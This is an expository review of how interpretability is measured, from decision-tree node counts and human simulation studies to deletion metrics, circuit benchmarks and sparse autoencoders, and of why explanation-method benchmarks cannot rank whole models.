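# Measuring how interpretable a model is: existing measures, their dependence on architecture, and what better ones would need

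## What it means to measure how interpretable a model is

Interpretability research studies what machine-learning models learn and why they behave as they do, whereas ordinary testing only records their outputs. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to examine the trained model to find out. They have developed many procedures for doing this and a fair number of ways to rank those procedures, but it is much less clear how to rank the models themselves by interpretability.

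A bank might have two models for deciding on loans. One is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, and the other is a small neural network. Each correctly predicts whether the applicant repaid for 90% of past applicants. Which model is easier to understand, and how would the bank show it?

The bank can measure the accuracy of both models in the same way. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pointed out that the usual metrics need only predictions and correct answers, so anyone can compute them for any model of this kind. Interpretability has no such shared unit. The bank could count the questions in the tree and the weights in the network (the numbers that training adjusts), but a question and a weight are different things, so a tree of 40 questions is not ten times clearer than a network of 400 weights. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable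 ML Under the Microscope*, studied many kinds of model and judged it impossible to compare interpretability directly across unlike classes. The paper therefore compared models only within families, using non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already asked how to compare a model that uses few input variables with one that uses few prototypes, which are stored typical cases that the model matches new cases against.

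### Scoring an explanation, a method or a model

People use the word "interpretability" for scores of quite different objects, which causes part of the confusion. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model and returns a description of it or of one of its outputs. Applied to the bank's network and one rejected applicant, such a method might return a short ranking, with debt ratio as the most important factor and the age of the account second. The bank can score that single ranking, for instance by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the network computes. It can score the method by running it on a thousand applicants or on several sorts of model. Or it can try to score the network with what we can call a model-level measure, a number meant to indicate how interpretable a whole model is, so that models can be compared.

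The textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* lists separate properties for explanations, such as stability (whether similar applicants get similar rankings), and for methods, such as portability (the range of models a method runs on). The chapter also warns against relying on comparisons between explanations to tell whether they are correct. Two models can make nearly the same predictions from different input variables, and their explanations should then differ. Real data also doesn't come with correct explanations to check against.

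Even scores for explanation methods do not share one scale. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes rating methods on simplicity, broadness (how widely an explanation applies) and fidelity, its term for faithfulness. It argues that no single set of formulas could cover every method, since one method assigns importance to pixels while another gives example images. These metrics help in choosing a method for a given model, but ranking methods on one model does not show whether a second model would be easier to explain.

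### Definitions and the measurements they imply

Lipton's paper is still the usual starting point for definitions, largely because he argues that interpretability is not a single concept. He divides the field into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works. He also distinguishes several kinds of transparency, each of which needs its own test.

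The strictest version of interpretability is simulatability. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. Experiments often use a looser definition, which is how well a person can predict the model's output from its input and a description of the model. Researchers could measure simulatability by showing people the model, giving them new inputs, and recording their answers and how long they take. Model size can stand in for the experiment, but the result depends on whether we count the whole model or only the part used for one prediction. A full decision tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions, too many to hold in mind, but each prediction uses only ten of them, which is easy.

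Decomposability is less demanding for the reader. It requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might pick out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The natural measure is the share of parts that somebody can describe correctly. Lipton cautions that such descriptions can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age or infancy, so "vaccination raises risk" can correctly describe the weight but be misleading about the effect of vaccination. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution. Showing this requires a proof, which gives little information about the particular model that training produces.

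Post-hoc explanation requires different evidence, showing that the explanation achieves a stated purpose. Lipton advises defining interpretability specifically before making any claim about it. He argues that linear models are not always more interpretable than deep networks. A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs may be neither simulatable nor decomposable, and a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

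Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call a model interpretable if it can be explained in understandable terms, however long the explanation. By this definition, the source code of Linux is interpretable although it would overwhelm a developer, and so is a very deep decision tree. Size then measures how efficiently one can interpret a model, but not whether one can interpret it at all. A decision tree with fewer nodes is more interpretable on Lipton's strict reading, whereas for Zhang and colleagues it only takes less work to interpret. Usage has not settled since. *GFGE* (2026) finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others reverse the order, and others use the words interchangeably.

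Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Their more lasting contribution is to classify evidence of interpretability by how close it comes to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, radiologists might use fracture-detection software with its explanations, and the experimenter would record whether they catch more errors. A fair comparison is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This method tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it requires expensive experts and careful design.

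Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would change the output. In the prediction task, the correct answer is the model's actual output, even when that output is wrong.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, instead of testing with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for a class of models that someone has already validated, for example in experiments with people. If experiments show that people can follow shallow trees better than deep ones, depth is a sensible score for trees, but those experiments don't justify scoring a neural network by its number of weights.

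### Reading the inside of a network

Explaining measures for neural networks requires a few more terms, because a network is not divided into parts that a person would recognise. A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU). The result on a given input is the neuron's activation. A neuron in an image classifier might have an activation of 0 on a photograph of the sea and 6 on one of a dog's snout.

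Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats or programming code, depending on context. Researchers therefore often look instead for features, which are directions in a model's internal activations. Each direction is taken to stand for one concept. In models that represent words as lists of numbers, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", which suggests that one direction stands for gender. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues discovered this word arithmetic. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the source of much of the current vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues cite it as one reason to treat features as directions. They admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. Defining features as whatever humans understand would exclude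 anything a model has discovered that people have not.

Which parts of a model look interpretable depends on the basis, the set of directions along which one reads the activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and "dog" produces the activations (1, 0) while "red" produces (0, 1). Each neuron then has one clear meaning. If the activations are rotated by 45 degrees, "dog" gives (0.71, 0.71) and "red" gives (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both concepts, so a score computed neuron by neuron would drop sharply, even though the layer holds the same information. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a rotation as an illustration in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and note that rotating back restores the original code.

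Architecture, meaning the kind of parts a model is built from and how they are connected, affects which basis makes sense. Where a layer applies a function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately, the neuron axes are special, and features are somewhat more likely to line up with them. Other parts of a model have no special axes, such as the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) read from and add to. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate gives a model that behaves identically, though every coordinate now means something different. Elhage and colleagues conclude that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense where the axes are special. A neuron-level score is therefore undefined, or arbitrary, for parts of some models.

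Superposition is a harder case than rotation. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues give an example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart.

- Feature 1 points along (1, 0), feature 2 along (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 along (−0.5, −0.87).
- If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. A ReLU deletes the negative values and recovers the feature exactly.
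- If all three are active at equal strength, the directions sum to zero, and the layer looks just as it does when nothing is active.

Two neurons can represent three features as long as the features are sparse, meaning rarely active together. No rotation can give each feature its own neuron, because there are more features than neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo this by learning to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In the example, it would ideally turn (−0.5, 0.87) into "entry 2, strength 1", with the other two entries inactive. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that SAE features are not a unique decomposition and that individual features may differ between independently trained autoencoders. An interpretability score computed through an SAE therefore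 depends partly on the SAE as well as on the model.

Features and neurons are candidates for what a model represents, and circuits are candidates for how it computes. A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that suffices for one behaviour. For example, a language model given "Mary and John went to the shop and John handed the bag to" should continue with "Mary", and researchers have traced this skill in one model to a group of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words. To test whether a head belongs to the circuit, they ablate it, which means setting its output to zero or to its average, and see what changes. If the model stops answering "Mary", the head mattered. Hu and colleagues caution that a drop in performance does not show what the head was doing, and that a small drop is weak evidence that the head did nothing, since later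 parts of the network can partly compensate for the loss.

### What a score has to survive

Any of these units can yield a number. Whether the number means anything is a question that school examiners know well. Consider a French vocabulary test of 100 questions, each with four possible answers. Someone who knows no French and guesses will get about 25 right. That is the chance baseline, the score of a person who understands nothing about the matter, and a mark of 30 should impress nobody. A common correction rescales the result so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

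(share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for chance, a score of 60% correct becomes 0.47 with four options but only 0.20 with two, so raw percentages from tests of different formats are not comparable. The accuracy expected by chance also depends on what the guesser knows. If the bank's network rejects nine applicants in ten, a person who always predicts "rejected" will simulate it with 90% accuracy without understanding how it works.

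A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when irrelevant choices in the procedure change. If a pupil scores 82 on one version of the test and 51 on another the next day, the test is unreliable. A measure is valid if it tracks what it is meant to track. A pupil who has memorised the word list may score 95 every time and still be unable to order a meal. This is the sense in which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient. Evidence for validity has to come from outside the test. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), it includes agreement with related measures and a lack of agreement with unrelated ones. For the pupil, one might check whether the mark agrees with the result of a conversation exam and whether it merely follows reading speed.

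A test should also work the same way for everyone who takes it, a property that *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls measurement invariance. The French test lacks this property. Italian speakers will do better on it than Japanese speakers who have studied as much, because many French words resemble Italian ones. Similarly, an interpretability measure based on single neurons may favour a network whose features happen to align with individual neurons.

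### Four questions for any measure

Four questions bring out most of what a given number can and cannot support.

1. What is the unit? It may be a neuron, a feature, a weight, a circuit, a tree node or the whole model. A high average over units does not show that anyone can follow how they work together.
2. Who or what does the understanding? It can be an expert, a lay participant, a language model standing in for a person, or nobody at all, as when a program counts nodes.
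3. What counts as success? Shi and colleagues distinguish six strengths of claim about a feature. Near the bottom, some procedure can read it from the activations; at the top, an account built on it predicts behaviour in cases to which nobody fitted the account. A description that sounds right to a reader may satisfy neither.
4. To which models can one apply the measure? The formula may run on a single architecture, or run on several and mean something different in each.

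For the bank, tree depth can't serve as a common measure because it doesn't apply to the network. Its unit is the node, it involves no reader, and smaller values count as better. Asking loan officers to predict each model's decisions looks more promising, since for both models the unit is the whole model, the reader is a person, and success is accuracy above chance. But the officers need a description of each model to read. The tree can serve as its own description, while someone has to choose an explanation method to produce one for the network. If the officers then predict the network's decisions badly, the cause may be the network, the method or the officers' training.

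## Why benchmarks of explanation methods do not score models

If loan officers are bad at predicting what the bank's network will do, the bank can switch to another explanation method and repeat the test. Most evaluations in interpretability research follow this pattern. Researchers apply several explanation methods to each of a few trained models, then rank the methods. Their tables give a score for every pairing of a model with a method, but these scores don't support a ranking of the models, for reasons that become clear from how a score is produced.

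### How a heatmap gets its score

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, one of the broadest of these benchmarks. It covers 17 methods that explain a single prediction of a vision model with a heatmap showing how important each part of the input was. Fourteen are attribution methods, which credit the output to parts of the input. Occlusion, for example, covers each patch of an image in turn and records how much the output changes. The other three work only on transformers because they use attention weights, the numbers that govern how much information one position takes from another.

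The benchmark has three datasets of images, three of 3D medical scans and three of point clouds (shapes stored as points in space). For each kind of data, Klein and colleagues used two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the input, and one transformer. They scored the heatmaps with 20 metrics, of which 11 concern faithfulness, six robustness (whether a small change to the input leaves the heatmap much the same) and three complexity (how concise the heatmap is). They used 50 inputs for each of 7,560 combinations, which produced 378,000 scores.

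Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced deletion, a faithfulness metric, in *RISE*. They reasoned that removing the cause of a decision should force the model to change that decision.

1. Run the model on the image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Sort the pixels by the heatmap, most important first.
3. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, run the model on the damaged image and record the probability again.
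4. Repeat until no pixels remain, plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A low score is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on. Suppose a picture of a dog has four patches and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. One heatmap ranks the patches snout, ear, grass, sky, and removing them in that order takes the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If we join the points with straight lines, the area under them is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.25. A heatmap with the reverse order might take the probability to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives 0.70, so the first heatmap is more faithful. A companion metric, insertion, starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a large area is good.

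A second model might react to the damage in the same proportions but be less confident, with every probability two thirds as large. With the same heatmap, its deletion score would be 0.17, a third better than the first model's, though nobody would find the second model easier to understand. Its insertion score would be a third worse.

Something like this may have happened in the original experiments. Petsiuk and colleagues scored four methods on two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Their own method, RISE, hides random parts of the image many times and assigns more importance to the parts that were visible when the model was confident.

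| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window (a form of occlusion) | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column of the table, but the better-scoring model depends on the metric. With all four methods, VGG16 has the better deletion score and ResNet50 the better insertion score. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, as they would expect from the stronger classifier, but this holds only for insertion. If ResNet50 is simply the more confident model, its curves would lie higher throughout and produce this pattern, though they did not test that explanation.

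Models may also react differently to damaged images, which are unlike anything in their training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a blank canvas for a balloon. Klein and colleagues note that as the image disappears, the probability drifts towards 0.5 in a task with two classes but can approach 0 in a task with many, so the areas under the curve are not comparable between tasks. Studies also differ in how much of the image they use. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions some that use only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. It also proposes training models to score better on the two metrics, which makes sense only because the scores depend on the model as well as on the heatmap.

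### What moves a ranking

Klein and colleagues consider the raw scores to have "no semantic meaning" and analyse ranks instead. A method's rank depends heavily on the metric, even among metrics meant to capture faithfulness. On images, Occlusion ranks second or third of the 17 methods on three of these metrics and 14th or lower on four others, including deletion. This is partly because one of the favourable metrics blanks out whole regions, much as Occlusion does, while deletion removes pixels in small batches. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs, ranks first on one faithfulness metric and 11th or lower on the other ten.

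Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agree on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. For Occlusion and three other methods, the metrics did so in only about 27% of cases. ROAD, a metric designed to avoid deletion's problem with unnatural images, correlates negatively with deletion and closely related metrics. The choice of a single metric therefore partly determines which method ranks first.

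Architecture has much less influence. Expected Gradients, which compares the input with a sample of reference inputs, ranks first for faithfulness on images with both convolutional networks and transformers. There are exceptions. Grad-CAM++, which builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network, ranks 4th of 14 on convolutional networks and 14th of 17 on transformers (11th excluding the attention methods). For robustness on images, LRP drops from joint first on convolutional networks to 14th on transformers. But Klein and colleagues had to use a different rule for sharing out the output in transformers, because the rules they used in convolutional networks do not carry over. Using LRP to compare the two architectures would therefore mix up the difference in rules with the difference in models.

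These stable rankings help someone choose a method for a new network. They do not show which architecture is easier to explain, because ranking discards the level of the scores. If every method scored 20 points lower on transformers, their order would not change. Klein and colleagues state that LATEC compares methods with one another and does not establish how faithful any one of them is in general.

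### Benchmarks with a planted answer

Deletion is an indirect test because nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be. A more direct test uses models whose inner workings are known in advance. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to contain specified circuits, so the results of a circuit-finding method can be checked against those circuits.

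Each of 85 of them began as a short program. A tool called Tracr can translate such a program directly into the weights of a transformer, but the result doesn't resemble a trained network, because most of its weights are zero and it has no superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new network for each program and assigned each step of the program to one part of the network. During training, they ran the program and the network on one input, replaced the value of a step with the value it would have had on a second input, and made the same replacement in the assigned part of the network. They adjusted the weights until the program and the network gave the same output after the replacement.

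This older technique still allows parts without an assignment to affect the output. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2 and the assigned part does so correctly. Two unassigned parts might add x and subtract x, which cancel out until someone disturbs one of them. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by making replacements in the unassigned parts too and penalising any change in the output. They trained their main models until each one passed both tests on every validation example. The 86th model contains a simplified version of the circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.

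They then compared five techniques for finding circuits on 16 of the models. ACDC, which removes connections that matter little to the output, clearly beat a technique that learns which components to switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier work on ordinary models had not settled which of the two was better. A faster technique that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version of it came close to ACDC.

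This comparison of methods has a firmer basis than LATEC's, but it doesn't measure how interpretable an ordinary model is. Gupta and colleagues put the circuits into the models themselves, and each model performs a single task, with too few features to show superposition. They note that the true circuits are unknown in the models people actually want to understand. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, also evaluates methods. Barez and colleagues describe it as a set of standard tasks for assessing the circuits and causal variables, such as features, that researchers have found.

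### A framework for claims about a model

Barez and colleagues propose a five-dimension framework meant to suit any method for studying the inside of a network. They want researchers to report all five dimensions instead of only the most flattering one.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effect of intervening on the components | Correlation between the two |
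| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for | Performance recovered when a reconstruction replaces the original activations |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that should not matter | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Share of performance lost when one ablates them |
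| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model |

Under their protocol, users first specify the model, the layers and the behaviour, then choose baselines, and only then apply the method. The model is thus part of the question, and the scores belong to the claim that somebody makes about it. This matters because several of the formulas look as if they would allow comparisons between models. The necessity score of a circuit, for instance, is

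1 − (performance with the circuit ablated) / (performance of the intact model)

The formula divides by the model's own performance, but this does not put all models on one scale. Suppose a model chooses correctly between two names 90% of the time, and ablating its circuit reduces it to guessing, at 50%. The necessity score is 1 − 50/90 = 0.44, although the model has lost the skill completely. If it chose among a hundred names with the same accuracy, guessing would yield 1% and the score would be 0.99. Barez and colleagues recommend also ablating the same number of random components, which shows whether 0.44 is high for this model but does not make it comparable with 0.99.

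The last row of the table comes closest to a model-level measure, because it involves people predicting what the model will do. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. If people predict one model correctly 90% of the time unaided and 95% with an explanation, and another model 50% and 80% of the time, the first explanation has a utility of 5 points and the second has 30. Yet people understand the first model better in both conditions. Subtracting the unaided score is the right way to judge an explanation, but comparing the models requires that score.

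### The score that a comparison of models would need

The difference between the two kinds of comparison is easy to state formally. Let S(m, e) be the score obtained with explanation method e on model m, where higher is better. To compare methods, researchers fix a set of models and vary e, for instance by averaging S(m, e) over the models. To compare models, one has to vary m, and then something must be done about e. Fixing one method would reward whichever model happens to suit it. What we want to know is how well one can understand the model at all, which is the best score over all methods:

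I(m) = max over e of S(m, e)

The maximum is over every possible explanation method, including ones nobody has invented yet, but researchers test only a few in a benchmark. Here is a case with two models and two methods.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Model B | 65 | 85 | 85 |
| Average over models | 72.5 | 72.5 | |

Suppose method 1 scores 80 on model A and 65 on model B, while method 2 scores 60 on A and 85 on B. The benchmark averages each method's scores, so the methods tie at 72.5. The order of the models depends on the method, since A leads by 15 points with method 1 and B leads by 25 with method 2. Taking the best score so far for each model puts B ahead, 85 to 80. But if a third method scores 95 on A and 70 on B, A takes the lead, although neither model has changed.

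A measured score is therefore at best a lower bound on I(m). If the metric is valid, a high score shows that good explanations of the model exist. A low score may mean that the model is hard to understand or that the method is weak. Two lower bounds can't establish which of two models is more interpretable. Showing that B is more interpretable than A would require a lower bound for B and an upper bound for A, such as a proof that no explanation of A can score above 84, and benchmarks don't provide upper bounds.

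For some metrics, finding the best score is more feasible than this suggests. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, searched directly for the highest-scoring explanation. Their model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation ranked a sentence's words by importance. A ranking scores well if deleting the top words quickly lowers the model's confidence and putting them back first quickly restores it. A sentence of 19 words, the average length, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to try. Zhou and Shah therefore built each ranking word by word, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at every step.

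The search reached 0.720. On the same model, the best existing method, LIME, scored 0.649, a simple gradient method scored 0.218, and a random ranking scored 0.006. Someone who had tried only the gradient method would have underestimated this model's score by more than a factor of three. The 0.720 is also a lower bound, since the search skips most rankings.

Knowing the maximum does not always help, either. Zhou and Shah discuss another metric that measures whether the ranking of the words agrees with the effect of deleting each word on its own. Occlusion defines importance as that effect, so it scores a perfect 1.0 on any model. The best score over all methods is therefore the same for every model and can't distinguish between them. Any measure of faithfulness has this weakness if anything may count as an explanation, because a complete list of the weights perfectly matches what the model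 computes. The maximum is only informative when S also reflects what a reader can understand, for example by limiting the length of the explanation or by testing people.

### Why model-level measures are few

The score also depends on who reads the explanation. Barez and colleagues observe that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in the field where the model is used, or the reverse. A radiologist might find a heatmap over a scan helpful but a circuit diagram useless. The score should therefore be S(m, e, r), where r is the reader, and the ranking of two models could reverse when the reader changes.

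Testing readers is also expensive. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion partly to avoid the effort of human evaluation, and Barez and colleagues list human studies as a bottleneck of their framework. Comparing models multiplies the cost. Two models, five methods and two audiences make 20 conditions, and with 30 participants in each, a study would need 600 people if nobody took part twice. Experiments on single neurons in vision networks give an idea of how quickly the cost grows.

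An automatic score would take less work, but researchers have nothing to check it against. Zhou and Shah call the evaluation of correctness "fundamentally ill-posed", because an explanation is meant to reveal reasoning that we cannot otherwise access. When comparing methods on one model, researchers can partly get around this by testing which heatmap better predicts the effect of damaging the input. They have no such common test for different models, because the same damage may affect each model differently.

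Explanations of two models also have no common unit, even when both models are neural networks. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers studying the same behaviour may describe its circuit in terms of whole attention modules, learned features or single neurons. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier surveys of the field and reports that the lack of agreed metrics is one of the points on which they agree. Scoring models by success at a practical task, such as auditing them for a hidden flaw, would avoid the problem of units but leave the choice of tools open.

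Finally, there has been little demand for ranking models. Post-hoc methods leave the trained model unaltered, as Wan and colleagues note, so their users already have a model and need to know which method to apply to it. Klein and colleagues likewise designed LATEC around the question of which method to use or avoid for a given problem. The 18 earlier evaluations of explanation methods that they tabulated all used images, and such studies typically rely on one or two metrics for each criterion. A ranking of models would mainly help people who have yet to choose or design one, and the easiest models for them to start with are those small enough for a person to work through.

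## Small models: counting parts, simulation by people and the cost of formal answers

The obvious measure for a small model is its size. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, researchers count the nonzero coefficients. For a decision tree, they count the nodes, which include both the questions and the leaves that hold the decisions. Anyone can reproduce these counts exactly, and among models of the same type, fewer parts plausibly make a model easier to follow.

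Billa used both counts in a comparison of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Methods that explicitly search for a compact structure took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". The paper also labels each method by the main kind of transparency it offers, with trees labelled simulatable, linear models decomposable, and nearest-neighbour methods algorithmically transparent. A node count and a coefficient count may therefore measure different properties, as well as having different units.

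### Seven nodes and seven coefficients

Suppose the bank has a tree with seven nodes, three of them questions and four of them leaves. The first question is whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year. If so, the bank approves the loan only if there is a guarantor; if not, only if the applicant's debt is low. The bank also has a linear rule with seven coefficients. Each of seven favourable facts adds one point, and the bank approves anyone with at least four points.

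A loan officer needs only two facts about an applicant to apply the tree, but between four and seven to apply the points rule, so the tree is simpler by that standard. The points rule is simpler for someone who wants to know how a guarantor affects the decision, because a guarantor adds one point to any applicant's score, whereas in the tree a guarantor matters only for applicants who missed a payment.

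We could try to settle the matter by translating one model into the other's form, but this works in only one direction. Rewriting the points rule as a tree takes 139 nodes, because the tree needs a separate branch for each order in which the favourable and unfavourable facts can appear. This suggests that a coefficient is worth about 20 nodes. However, the original tree can't be rewritten as a points rule, as four applicants show.

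| Applicant | Missed a payment | Guarantor | Low debt | Tree's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | no | approve |
| Ben | no | no | yes | approve |
| Carl | yes | no | yes | reject |
| Dora | no | yes | no | reject |

Each of the three facts is true of exactly one person in each pair, Anna and Ben or Carl and Dora. The two pairs therefore have the same combined total, whatever points we assign to the facts. To match the tree, Anna and Ben must both reach the threshold and Carl and Dora must both fall short of it, which is impossible if their totals are equal. No linear rule over these three facts reproduces the tree, so there is no fixed rate for converting nodes into coefficients.

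### Adding up scores

A composite index scores each model on several properties and combines the scores, which avoids the search for a common unit. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) proposes one for models trained on many tables of data and then applied to new ones, such as hospital records. The index, OpTFM, has six metrics: generalisation to new datasets, privacy, data efficiency, scalability, fairness, and how interpretable the predictions are to clinicians. Each metric combines several measurable sub-metrics with adjustable weights.

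The weights come from the application's priorities. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues applied the index to eight models for two purposes, screening for iron deficiency and predicting heart failure, and the same metrics produced different rankings. The weights alone can decide which model ranks higher. For example, if one model scores 0.9 on interpretability and 0.5 on everything else, and another scores 0.5 on interpretability and 0.8 on everything else, the first wins only if interpretability has more than about 43% of the weight. A hospital may have good reasons for choosing 30% or 60%, but those reasons depend on what the hospital needs, not on how well anyone understands either model.

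Adding scores also lets a strength in one area hide a failure in another. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues point out that a model fast enough for clinical use still cannot be deployed if it breaks privacy law. They therefore offer optional compound scores alongside the main ranking, such as one for the trade-off between efficiency and privacy. A more basic problem for measuring interpretability is that an index needs an interpretability score before it can weight one. If the sub-metrics measure different things in two architectures, no choice of weights will make the comparison valid.

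### Asking people to run the model

Experiments with people allow a more direct comparison, since a participant can try to work out the output of any model that fits on a page. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 people a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that turns its total into a probability) and a small neural network. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a check on basic addition and said they had made a full effort.

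Each participant first worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for one input. The researchers then changed one number in the input and asked for the new answer, this time without blanks for redoing the calculation. They trained the models on artificial data so that participants could not draw on knowledge of the subject. Every model classified its test data perfectly. The researchers also balanced the inputs so that guessing, or assuming the answer had not changed, would be right half the time.

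| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The scores in the first column, when corrected for chance, are 0.54 for the tree, 0.27 for the logistic regression and 0.20 for the network. The difference between the logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant. After the change, accuracy on the network was indistinguishable from guessing. On both questions together, the tree scored higher than the logistic regression, which scored higher than the network, and all three differences were significant.

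This does compare unlike models, but the models also differed in presentation. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the other two as arithmetic worksheets. The logistic regression worksheet included converting the total into a probability, with a suggestion to type the formula into Google, and then checking whether the result exceeded 0.5. The conversion is unnecessary, because the probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when the total is positive. A shorter worksheet for the same model might well have raised its score.

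Slack and colleagues hoped to replace such experiments with a simpler measure, the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on an input. In one of their trees, an input that reaches a leaf after five questions takes 17 operations, and one that reaches a leaf after ten takes 32. Unlike nodes, operations can be counted for any program. People took longer as the number of operations rose, both on the first input and after the change, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees.

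The other two kinds of model covered narrower ranges of operation counts, and these ranges did not overlap, so the effect of the number of operations is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but the experiment included no tree or linear model that took that many. Slack and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues with 900 participants, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy.

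*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) focused on how models are presented, and reported four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a linear model that had either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Within each of these groups, some saw the coefficients (for example, $350,000 per bathroom) while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each flat, and every group saw the same predictions for nearly all the flats, including the ten ordinary ones used in the main tests.

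In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw two inputs with their coefficients guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw eight inputs with coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients. Showing people a model's coefficients can therefore help or hinder simulation, depending on how many there are.

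Better simulation did not lead to better decisions. For ordinary flats, people would have done better by adopting the model's prediction, but those with the clear two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the opaque eight-input model. For an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model predicted far too high a price because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

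The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the American median and had the same results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the harm from seeing the coefficients disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the flat's odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing it out. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model's mistake. Among those who did, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference.

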